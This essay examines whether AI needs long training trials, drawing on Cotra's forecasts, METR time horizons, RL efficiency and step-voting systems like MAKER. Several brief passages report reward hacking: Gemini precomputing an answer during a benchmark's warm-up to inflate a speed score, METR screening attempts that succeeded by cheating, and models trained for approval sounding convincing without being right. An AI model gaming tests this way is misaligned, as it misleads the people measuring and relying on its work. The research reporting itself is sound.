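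The two sides disagree more about how much of the world's work resembles programming than about what models can do. The jobs that matter most for transformative AI are in science and technology. Many of these jobs have papers, data and code that a model can read, which favours Amodei's view. But Patel's objection is stronger for the parts of research that produce knowledge nobody has written down yet.

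### What agents learned from their own experience

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents use experience. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Chinese technology company Meituan, tested seven leading models in June and July 2026 on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The agents had between two and twelve hours per task to improve a working but deliberately poor solution. A program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's solution.

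To isolate the value of experience within a task, the researchers stopped each run about halfway and continued it in two ways. One agent carried on as before, while the other received the same half-finished solution but had its context, notes and code comments erased. The researchers then compared the next version each agent submitted, on the 32 tasks where they could do so for every model.

Six of the seven models scored higher with their experience, with average gains of 0.036 to 0.145. They avoided dead ends they had already explored and reused settings that had worked. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 lower on average because a few unfinished submissions scored zero, though experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. The comparison may understate the value of experience, because the half-finished solution already contained much of what the agent had learned. These gains came from hours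 of work, much longer than the one-minute tasks that Cotra dismissed in 2020.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest scores overall, gained the least of the six. Li and colleagues suggest that it could find strong solutions with little help from earlier exploration. If so, a model's prior knowledge can partly replace learning during the task.

Carrying lessons from one task to another worked less reliably. Each model wrote short notes on the lessons from a task it had completed, then attempted other tasks of the same kind with and without the notes. This test is close to Patel's saxophone lesson. Across 19 tasks, the notes raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 and GPT-5.5's by 0.063, left Opus 4.7's almost unchanged, and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

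The helpful notes were mostly about general working habits. DeepSeek's model wrote notes about checking the task's rules and undoing failed changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Specific tricks transferred badly. Opus spent six rounds trying a technique from the earlier task, storing answers for reuse, even though the inputs almost never repeated. Gemini carried over a way of cheating. On a task about computing a cryptographic code quickly, it worked out the answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although its code was no faster.

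*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points the same way. It put eleven variants of leading models through a fixed sequence of office-style tasks, with their parameters frozen and their notes carried forward, and concluded that continual learning was still a key challenge for such agents. But none of these results show how a person would have done. That matters because Cotra's standard was learning about as efficiently as a person, and human engineers also misapply tricks from their last project.

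This ability is also hard to measure. According to *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a stronger model that learns nothing may beat a weaker one that learns, unless the tasks share a hidden pattern that no model could know from its training. The benchmark's tasks, which cover six fields, contain such patterns. In ordinary work, a customer doesn't care whether good performance comes from prior training or from experience, so a more capable model may often be an adequate substitute for one that learns.

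### Is a generation the right length?

Even if a model must learn to learn, each trial may not have to last a year. Cotra reasoned that bees, crows and dogs can all learn things their ancestors never encountered, and that dogs can learn complicated jobs, such as guiding blind people, over months. She inferred that hundreds of millions of generations of selection had improved how brains develop, pay attention and change with experience.

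But natural selection acted on very little information about how well an animal learned. An animal's number of surviving offspring also depends on its health, strength and luck, and the result arrives once per lifetime. A crow that works out how to open a nut gets feedback within minutes, and may do something similar thousands of times before it dies, but selection could act only on the combined effect on its number of surviving offspring. A developer who wants better learners can score each episode separately, so the length of a generation reflects how crude the signal was more than how long learning takes.

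By Cotra's definition of the effective horizon, evolution's horizon was probably much longer than a generation, because the outcome of one lifetime is far too noisy to show whether a small change helped. A developer's horizon could be much shorter than a generation.

In Cotra's video-game example, the horizon depended on how long the skill takes to learn, and was only an hour. By that rule, a model that must master a field of research might still need trials lasting months, unless practice on skills that are quick to learn also makes it better at learning slow ones. Some such transfer must be possible because, as Cotra noted, people can work toward outcomes much more than a generation away.

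The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which must include whatever evolution found about how to learn as well as the instructions for the rest of the body. The genome is far too small to hold a modern model's parameters, so Patel thinks evolution found something like a good learning procedure and good goals for it, and that the equivalent of training happens during each lifetime. Cotra considered whether the genome's size limits how many long trials a model would need, with ordinary data from short trials making up the rest.

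The numbers would then be much less daunting. Suppose a model needs 22 trillion data points, including one year-long trial for each byte of the genome. About one data point in 30,000 would last a year. If the others lasted a second each, the average length would be about 18 minutes, or about an hour and a half if the long trials took five years.

Cotra found this idea more compelling than the idea of a network as compact as the genome, but she thought the poor results of meta-learning up to 2020 counted against both ideas. That objection is weaker now that agents make good use of several hours of their own experience, though nobody has shown that they can learn over months as people do.

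### A model that works alone

Cotra's argument is about a single model that has a transformative impact "on its own". She imagined a model, trained in 2020, that would make economic growth ten times faster within about four years. It would have to take over a wide range of jobs almost at once, or speed up research so much that some other technology transformed the economy soon afterwards. Either way, it would keep facing situations its training had not covered, and people couldn't work fast enough to help it much.

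A model could get by with less ability if it had help. Cotra gave the example of venture capital, where much of the work is learning about a new company and deciding whether to invest. A model could do that part very well and leave the long professional relationships to people. Law, medicine and consulting also include many separate cases that someone has to understand quickly. A combination of several systems could divide the work in a similar way, so transformative AI needs a single fast learner only if it comes from a single training run.

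By 2022 Cotra had largely dropped this requirement, even for research. She thought the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn new skills very efficiently, because automating most of the work of machine-learning research would be enough. AI progress would then speed up, and better learners would come later. Patel describes a similar plan at the leading companies, which is to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of inefficient learning.

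That plan depends on whether inefficient learners can do truly new research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that the first AI to match human AI researchers will rely heavily on the large amount of human writing about Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. When AI systems invent a different technique, there will be no textbooks or blog posts about it. Forethought expects data bottlenecks like this one to slow, but not prevent, the acceleration of AI progress.

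Weak learning is a more serious obstacle where the relevant experience is both slow and scarce. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task at once, but they can't all run the same election campaign or build the same company and then compare results. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Javed, his former student, argue more broadly that an agent must keep updating what it knows because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. They have started a company to build such agents with new learning algorithms. If they succeed, researchers will have written an efficient learning rule themselves, which Cotra thought unlikely, and there will be less need to find one through long trials.

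Cotra's argument therefore still gives some reason to expect long trials, but only for skills that a model can't learn from text or short practice, pick up during a session, or leave to someone else. Choosing which research programme to pursue for the next five years might be one such skill. A scientist sees the results of perhaps eight such choices in a career, so people must learn most of that skill from something other than the final result.

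## How models learn long tasks from mostly short feedback

A doctoral student learns to do research by reading papers, copying how her supervisor designs experiments, and hearing within days whether a draft is any good. Cotra listed several ways to give a model similar help, so that it could learn long tasks without waiting for the outcome of every attempt. She expected these methods to require a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought developers were more likely to get effective horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

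### Signals that arrive before the outcome

Cotra thought a model could learn some jobs with short feedback, such as answering customer-service calls. The developer pretrains a model on a large body of text, then trains it to predict what human representatives said in recorded calls. Once the model is taking calls, customers or supervisors rate the conversations, and reinforcement learning adjusts it toward higher ratings. Cotra guessed that the effective horizon would be much shorter than the few minutes a call lasts. Much of the training teaches the model to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every token. The right reply also tends to depend much more on what the customer has just said than on how the call will end.

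In this example, the model learns most of what it needs during pretraining. While learning to predict text, it picks up concepts it can reuse in many tasks, so it may need only a little training on each one. It is uncertain how well this works for long tasks, because text provides far more practice at short-range patterns than at long-range ones. Every sentence in a novel provides practice at grammar, but the whole novel provides only one example of a consistent plot. Cotra therefore expected language models to make more logical errors than grammatical errors over a long story.

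Imitating experts can teach a model more of a job. If a developer has records of engineers at work, a model can learn to predict each action from what came before, so every action provides feedback even if the project lasted a year. The engineers' choices also reflect what they learned from how earlier projects turned out. But the records must be detailed enough, and the model may copy a choice without learning when it would be a mistake. Imitation alone also does little to train a model to find better strategies than those in the records.

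Human ratings can stand in for an outcome that is years away. Cotra compared this to raising small children, who mostly act for the immediate approval of adults, including for homework and tooth-brushing, whose benefits come much later. A scientist could similarly give a model a high rating as soon as it designs a well-controlled experiment. Since her time is expensive, the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict her ratings. If recognising good work takes far fewer parameters than doing it, a modest number of ratings will be enough to train the reward model, which can then score many more attempts than any person could.

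Ratings are only as useful as the raters are good at predicting results. Experienced engineers can usually tell a sound design from a poor one before anyone builds it. Experts often disagree about which new research directions will succeed, so their approval is a much weaker guide in research, and a model trained heavily for approval may get better at sounding convincing.

In some tasks, the agent's own work is short but the outcome takes a long time. A model might design a bridge in an afternoon and then have it tested in a simulation of fifty years of traffic. Cotra expected simulations to use much less computation than the agent, so simulating a long outcome would add little to the total. Simulation doesn't help when the outcome has to happen in the real world, because the developer still has to wait for it. Developers can also break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train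 the model on those.

### Skills that carry over

Some skills that a model learns on short tasks also work on long ones. Cotra gave the example of a large model trained on arithmetic problems with one digit, two digits and so on. The most natural way to do well at all of these sizes is to learn the rules of arithmetic, which also work for much longer numbers. She thought some of the skills needed for transformative AI might be like this.

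Some parts of long tasks don't come up in short ones. Checking that a program runs is much the same in a one-hour project as in a one-year project, but someone who has only worked on one-hour projects, however many, has never had to maintain a design she regrets or take over from a colleague who left in the middle.

A long-range skill may still be cheap to learn if it is simple. In another of Cotra's examples, an agent has to control a complicated body, and it earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but each attempt gives quick feedback. Learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps per attempt, but there is almost nothing to learn. If the agent needs N short data points and M long ones, the average horizon in steps is

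(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With ten billion short data points and ten thousand long ones, the average is about 1.01. Cotra wasn't sure how well this represents real training, because nobody knows how to tell what fraction of a model's capacity goes to a given skill, or whether skills can be separated this cleanly.

Cotra's historical example was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. By her figures, a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained the system with a horizon of only about two minutes. It still beat strong human players, largely because it was very good at fast combat, while its strategy over the whole game was only decent. Cotra suggested that this broader strategy may have used fewer of the system's parameters and so needed fewer long examples.

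OpenAI Five never had to master the long-range part of the game, because its quick reactions made up for mediocre strategy. Similarly, in parts of science, a model that can run ten thousand cheap experiments may not need to be very good at choosing which to run. But if each experiment takes a year or costs a hundred million dollars, speed is a much weaker substitute for choosing well.

### How a few long trials change the average

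These substitutes might cover most of a long task and still leave something that a model can learn only from long trials. Even a small share of such trials can account for most of the training compute. If 1% of the data points have a horizon of one year, the average horizon is at least 1% of a year, or about 3.7 days, however short the rest are. Cotra's central estimate is H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the average horizon in seconds, so the training run would need about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. That is about 300,000 times the 10³⁰ FLOP it would need if every data point lasted one second.

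Cotra also considered a gentler model in which each skill carries over partly to the next longer timescale. The horizons run from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A share q of the data goes to one-second tasks, a share q of the remainder goes to ten-second tasks, and so on. The longest horizon takes whatever is left. In symbols, the average horizon in seconds is

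H = q · [1 + 10(1 − q) + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹.

Cotra gave the averages for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows follow from the same rule, and the last column again assumes H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

| q | Average horizon | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 9 × 10³² FLOP |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

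The result is so sensitive to q because each step up makes the horizon 10 times longer and leaves a fraction 1 − q of the remaining data. When q is below 0.9, longer horizons add more to the average than shorter ones. At q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these points make up more than half of the average. A run with 22 trillion data points would include 11 million of them.

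Nobody has measured q for any real job. Cotra began her investigation inclined to think that long-horizon training would account for most of the cost, and she ended it very uncertain. The people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive, and their different intuitions on this point seemed to be an important reason.

Treating long trials as a fixed percentage of the data may be a mistake. In Cotra's formula, a larger model needs more data points, so if 1% of them are long trials, it also needs more long trials. But in her example of the agent that must go left, the number of long trials needed depends on how much there is to learn about direction. Giving the agent a more complicated body would add only short data points, so the share of long ones would fall.

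### One reward after a million tokens

Developers now train language models directly on fairly long tasks. A typical task has a result that a program can check, such as making broken software pass its tests. The model reasons, runs commands and reads the output, perhaps for hundreds of steps, and gets feedback only at the end. It usually makes several attempts at the same task. The training algorithm then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. It doesn't identify which steps made the difference, so it reinforces a useless step in a successful attempt as much as the crucial one. Over many attempts, the useful steps are reinforced more because they appear more often in the better attempts.

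In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn per token from reinforcement learning (RL) and from pretraining. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A language model chooses each token from 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so learning the correct one provides at most about 16 bits. For most of pretraining, the model can already guess most of what comes next, so it gains perhaps 3 bits per token.

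A pass or a fail provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model produced about a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Training on such tasks would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimated that the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

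Even one bit is the best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is one half and only about 0.08 when p is 1%. A task far beyond the model's ability therefore teaches it almost nothing, and neither does one that it nearly always completes. Both are awkward for long tasks. A new model fails at most of them, and a model that succeeds 95% of the time still needs practice before a business can rely on it.

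These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. A developer can award partial credit, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a repair worked, whereas much of the information in pretraining is about details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

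Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining gave language models their breadth. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, Ord expected models to improve mainly in the areas that developers choose to train. If he is right, learning to complete a long programming project may not teach a model to complete a long biology project.

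A developer can afford a fair amount of reinforcement learning on long tasks, even though Ord's numbers make it look hopelessly expensive. If a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, then spends another 10 trillion on attempts that last a million tokens each, the second stage doubles the total cost, assuming every token costs the same. At four tokens per subjective second, each attempt lasts nearly three subjective days, which is well into Cotra's medium range. But the attempts yield only 10 million rewards, against 10 trillion data points from pretraining, so the average horizon is still about half a second. For long attempts to make up 1% of the data points, the company would need about 100 billion of them, ten thousand times as many. It could therefore afford long-horizon training if millions of attempts were enough, but not if the model needed hundreds of billions.

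Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines the gains from such training so far. In OpenAI's published charts, letting a reasoning model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Developers could afford increases of this size because they had started with very little, perhaps 1% of what they spent on pretraining. In July 2025, an xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning would make the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought there might be another jump or two in reasoning ability before further increases became impractical.

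The link he drew between scarce information and slow gains is weaker than it looks. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, each further tenfold increase would still bring as large a gain as it does in pretraining. The gains shrink only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on. Longer attempts could explain part of this. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts already made, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much computation allows only ten times as many attempts. Developers can reduce this effect, for example by limiting the length of attempts. They can also spend more on good training tasks, which matter more as computation becomes the larger expense.

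### Making long tasks easier to learn from

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning papers. The model reads a paper, writes code for its methods and runs the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and produce more text than fits in the model's context window, so the researchers considered it infeasible to train on complete attempts from the start.

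The researchers first trained KLong to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. They collected thousands of Claude's long attempts and cut each one into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window. Every piece began with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, so the goal was always in context. KLong then learned to predict what Claude had done at each step. On PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, its average score rose from 38.6% to 55.9%. Its average attempt also lengthened from 1.5 hours to 8.9 hours.

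The researchers then applied reinforcement learning in three stages. In the first, they stopped every attempt after two hours, and another model graded the unfinished code against a detailed list of criteria, so an attempt could earn partial credit for the work the agent had completed. They raised the limit to four hours in the second stage and six in the third. The score rose to 57.3% after the first stage, 58.7% after the second and 62.6% after the third, still below Claude's 69.8%.

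Imitation, which gives feedback on every token, accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement. The six-hour stage added more than the two shorter stages combined, which suggests that some of what the model needed to learn didn't come up in shorter attempts. But every stage also added more training, so the longer time limit may not explain all of the gain.

KLong improved only slightly at other kinds of work after reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it solved 314 of 500 problems, up from 304 before. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it solved 8 of 48, up from 7. Gains this small could be due to chance. They fit Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills it trains, although KLong is only one fairly small model.

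Developers also need a supply of long tasks, and artificial ones are often shorter than they look. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system that tries to fix this automatically. It turns a piece of professional work into a command-line task, and an agent that hasn't seen the solution attempts it. If the agent can skip the hard part, for instance because the files already contain the function it was supposed to write, the system rebuilds the task to remove the shortcut. Later it adds requirements that depend on earlier results, which makes the task longer without turning it into several unrelated ones.

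The researchers produced 1,535 tasks this way and kept 2,852 attempts at them by a DeepSeek model. The attempts averaged 53 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for tasks from other published methods. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, to imitate the attempts, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another team trained the same model on 32,000 attempts and reached 52.8%. This shows that a few thousand good examples can improve a model substantially. It doesn't prove that longer examples are better, because the two sets of attempts differ in more than length.

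The training also helped with other kinds of work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the share of tasks the model completed rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. In one research exercise, the models had up to 12 hours to combine several camera views into a single 3D scene. The original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had done well on a measure it had devised itself, which used only one of the views. The newly trained model kept testing and revising its method, and its final result scored 27% higher.

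TerminalHorizon used no reinforcement learning, and KLong learned mostly by imitation. In both cases, the smaller model copied a model that could already do long tasks. Copying is an efficient way to pass on such skills with dense feedback, but it doesn't show how the first model acquired them. Only the companies that trained the leading models know how much practice on long tasks that took.

### What measured time horizons show

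The best outside evidence on the leading models comes from METR's time horizons, which give the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical task of several hours involves debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Rising time horizons therefore reflect improvement at tasks whose parts depend on one another, not just an ability to keep working for longer.

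METR normally measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it. These people have about five years' experience but are new to the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for attempts that succeeded by cheating.

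METR's original set of tasks, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is a little more than tripling each year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has since fallen to roughly 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times the time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025.

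The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The human times are least certain for long tasks. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

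A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons came from crossing this range, where difficulty barely rose. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people needed, and the latest models' horizons are well beyond it.

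These results are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic view of long-horizon training. Within a few years, models progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about a week, and no company could have trained them on billions of year-long trials in that time. The models learned the necessary skills from some mixture of pretraining, imitation and practice on tasks much shorter than Cotra's long range.

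It is much harder to tell how far skills carried over from short tasks to long ones, because METR's chart doesn't show how long the training tasks were. AI agents work faster than people, so an agent's attempt at a task that takes a person a week may last a day or less, and a company could run a great many such attempts during training. If the leading companies do this, the rise in time horizons shows that direct practice on long tasks is feasible, but provides little evidence about whether skills carry over. If they train mostly on tasks of an hour or two, the same rise would be strong evidence that short practice is enough.

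The companies could settle this by publishing how long their training tasks are and how much computation they spend on each length, but they treat such details as trade secrets. OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of computation from its charts, and Ord had to estimate the length of attempts from DeepSeek's published models and METR's tests. Even evaluators with special access can't report much of what they see. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

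For some tasks that models still do badly, the shortage of reliable feedback seems to matter more than the length of the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has to take very long, but a program can't easily check the answers, so developers have had trouble using reinforcement learning on them. Choosing a research direction has both problems, since nobody can check the choice when it is made and the results may take years.

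## Building long tasks out of short, checked steps

Developers have no cheap way to train a model to choose a research direction, but much other long work consists of short steps that are easier to learn. A system that combines these steps might do the whole job without having trained on it. Karnofsky's example was an essay, which a writer produces one sentence at a time. If a model can write a good next sentence given the title, an outline and the text so far, a simple program can call it two hundred times to produce an essay, even if no training task was longer than a sentence. The program can also call the model to write the outline and to check for sentences that contradict the earlier text, so that they can be rewritten.

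On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky also considered the possibility that AI would first match anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. If long tasks split well into short steps, a system could complete valuable projects early in that progression. The effective horizon in Cotra's formula would stay short, and longer tasks would require more compute when developers run the model rather than when they train it.

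### Training on the combined result

Paul Christiano, the researcher who advised Cotra, proposed a way to turn composed work back into training, called iterated distillation and amplification. He intended it mainly as a way to keep capable AI systems aligned with what people want. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. A person or a model splits a task that is too long for the current model into parts it can handle.
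2. Copies of the model solve the parts.
3. The person or model combines the answers.
4. The developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly.

The first three steps are the amplification, because many copies working together can do more than one copy can alone, and the last is the distillation. In the next cycle, the new model can take on parts as long as the previous whole task. If each cycle made the tasks a model can manage ten times longer, four cycles would take it from one-minute tasks to 10,000-minute tasks, about a month of full-time work. The combined answers provide the training targets, so the developer would never have to wait for a month-long attempt to succeed or fail.

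But the cycle doesn't guarantee that those answers are right. The new model learns any mistakes in them, and the next cycle builds on that model.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps. The task then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. For a 10,000-step task to succeed half the time, the error rate per step must be about 7 in 100,000.

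Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this formula to give the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At the same odds, an error rate of 0.1% allows 693 steps, and 0.01% allows about 6,900. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. The length of tasks that models complete can therefore grow steadily even as gains on short tests look smaller every year.

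Checking the steps has the same effect as making the model more accurate. If checks catch and repair 99% of errors, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.01%, and 100 steps succeed about 99% of the time. The formula also treats every uncaught error as fatal, although in a lot of real work someone can find a mistake a week later and still fix it.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with a system called MAKER. They applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models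 that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

MAKER used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. MAKER discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It repeated the call for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

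If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The researchers chose a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move, although one step took 18 rounds of voting.

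Very small steps also kept the cost down. With one move per call, the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. If each call had to produce several moves, the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers would rarely match exactly and the votes would be split among them.

A short conventional program can solve this puzzle, and the prompt told the model how. The experiment shows that unreliable parts can carry out a known plan for a very long time. Finding a plan is a different task, and Meyerson and colleagues likewise distinguish "execution" from "insights". In a preliminary extension, agents voted on how to split a problem in two and then solved the parts, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. For the method to work more widely, someone must find steps simple enough that the right answer is more likely than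 any wrong one. The researchers leave open whether such steps exist for every important problem.

### Why a long record can do harm

Each call in MAKER started without a transcript of the earlier calls. Sinha and colleagues found that such a transcript can make a model perform worse. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

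To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models handled a long record well if it was correct, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes. A likely reason is that these models learned to continue text in the same pattern as what came before.

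Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem and could also do much more in one turn. When the researchers asked for the sum of many words at once, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The same arithmetic might explain how success falls with length on realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25%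 chance of finishing a two-day task.

If an agent fails at a constant rate over the course of a task, it should be 80% reliable on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% reliable on tasks about 1/70 as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% reliability and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

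exp(−(t/λ)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most at high reliability. If an agent completes 40-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies that it completes 35-minute tasks about 99% of the time. If k is 0.6, tasks must be only about two minutes long for the agent to be that reliable. The curve that METR uses fits slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, puts the task length for 99% reliability about twenty times higher. So nobody can say with much confidence how short the steps must be before an agent almost never fails at them.

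Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the falling failure rate can't show that agents get better at a task or repair their mistakes as they go. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Even if an agent's failure rate stayed constant within each task, averaging easy and hard tasks together would make the rate appear to fall.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, as the simple formula assumes. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, each model attempted the same artificial problem at two lengths, and Zhao compared its accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. This is a good reason to give each call only the information it needs, as MAKER did.

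### When mistakes are not independent

An agent whose errors cluster can still complete most long tasks. If it fails every step of one project in a hundred and makes no errors in the rest, its error rate per step is 1%, but 99% of its projects succeed. However, clustered errors are harder for the developer to remove, because a second attempt or a checker is likely to go wrong in the same places.

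Suppose one mistake in ten comes from a misunderstanding that the model and its checker share, and the checks miss all of these but catch 99% of the others. The checks then catch about 89% of all mistakes and reduce an error rate of 1% per step to 0.11%, so a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 34% of the time. If the checks were independent, the error rate would fall to 0.01% and the task would succeed about 90% of the time.

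There is some evidence that a model's repeated attempts share mistakes, in both realistic and artificial tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Voting doesn't help on a task the model always fails. In the Towers of Hanoi, when the researchers tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two answers to a step were both wrong much more often than chance would predict. Discarding the badly formatted answers instead removed some of the shared errors.

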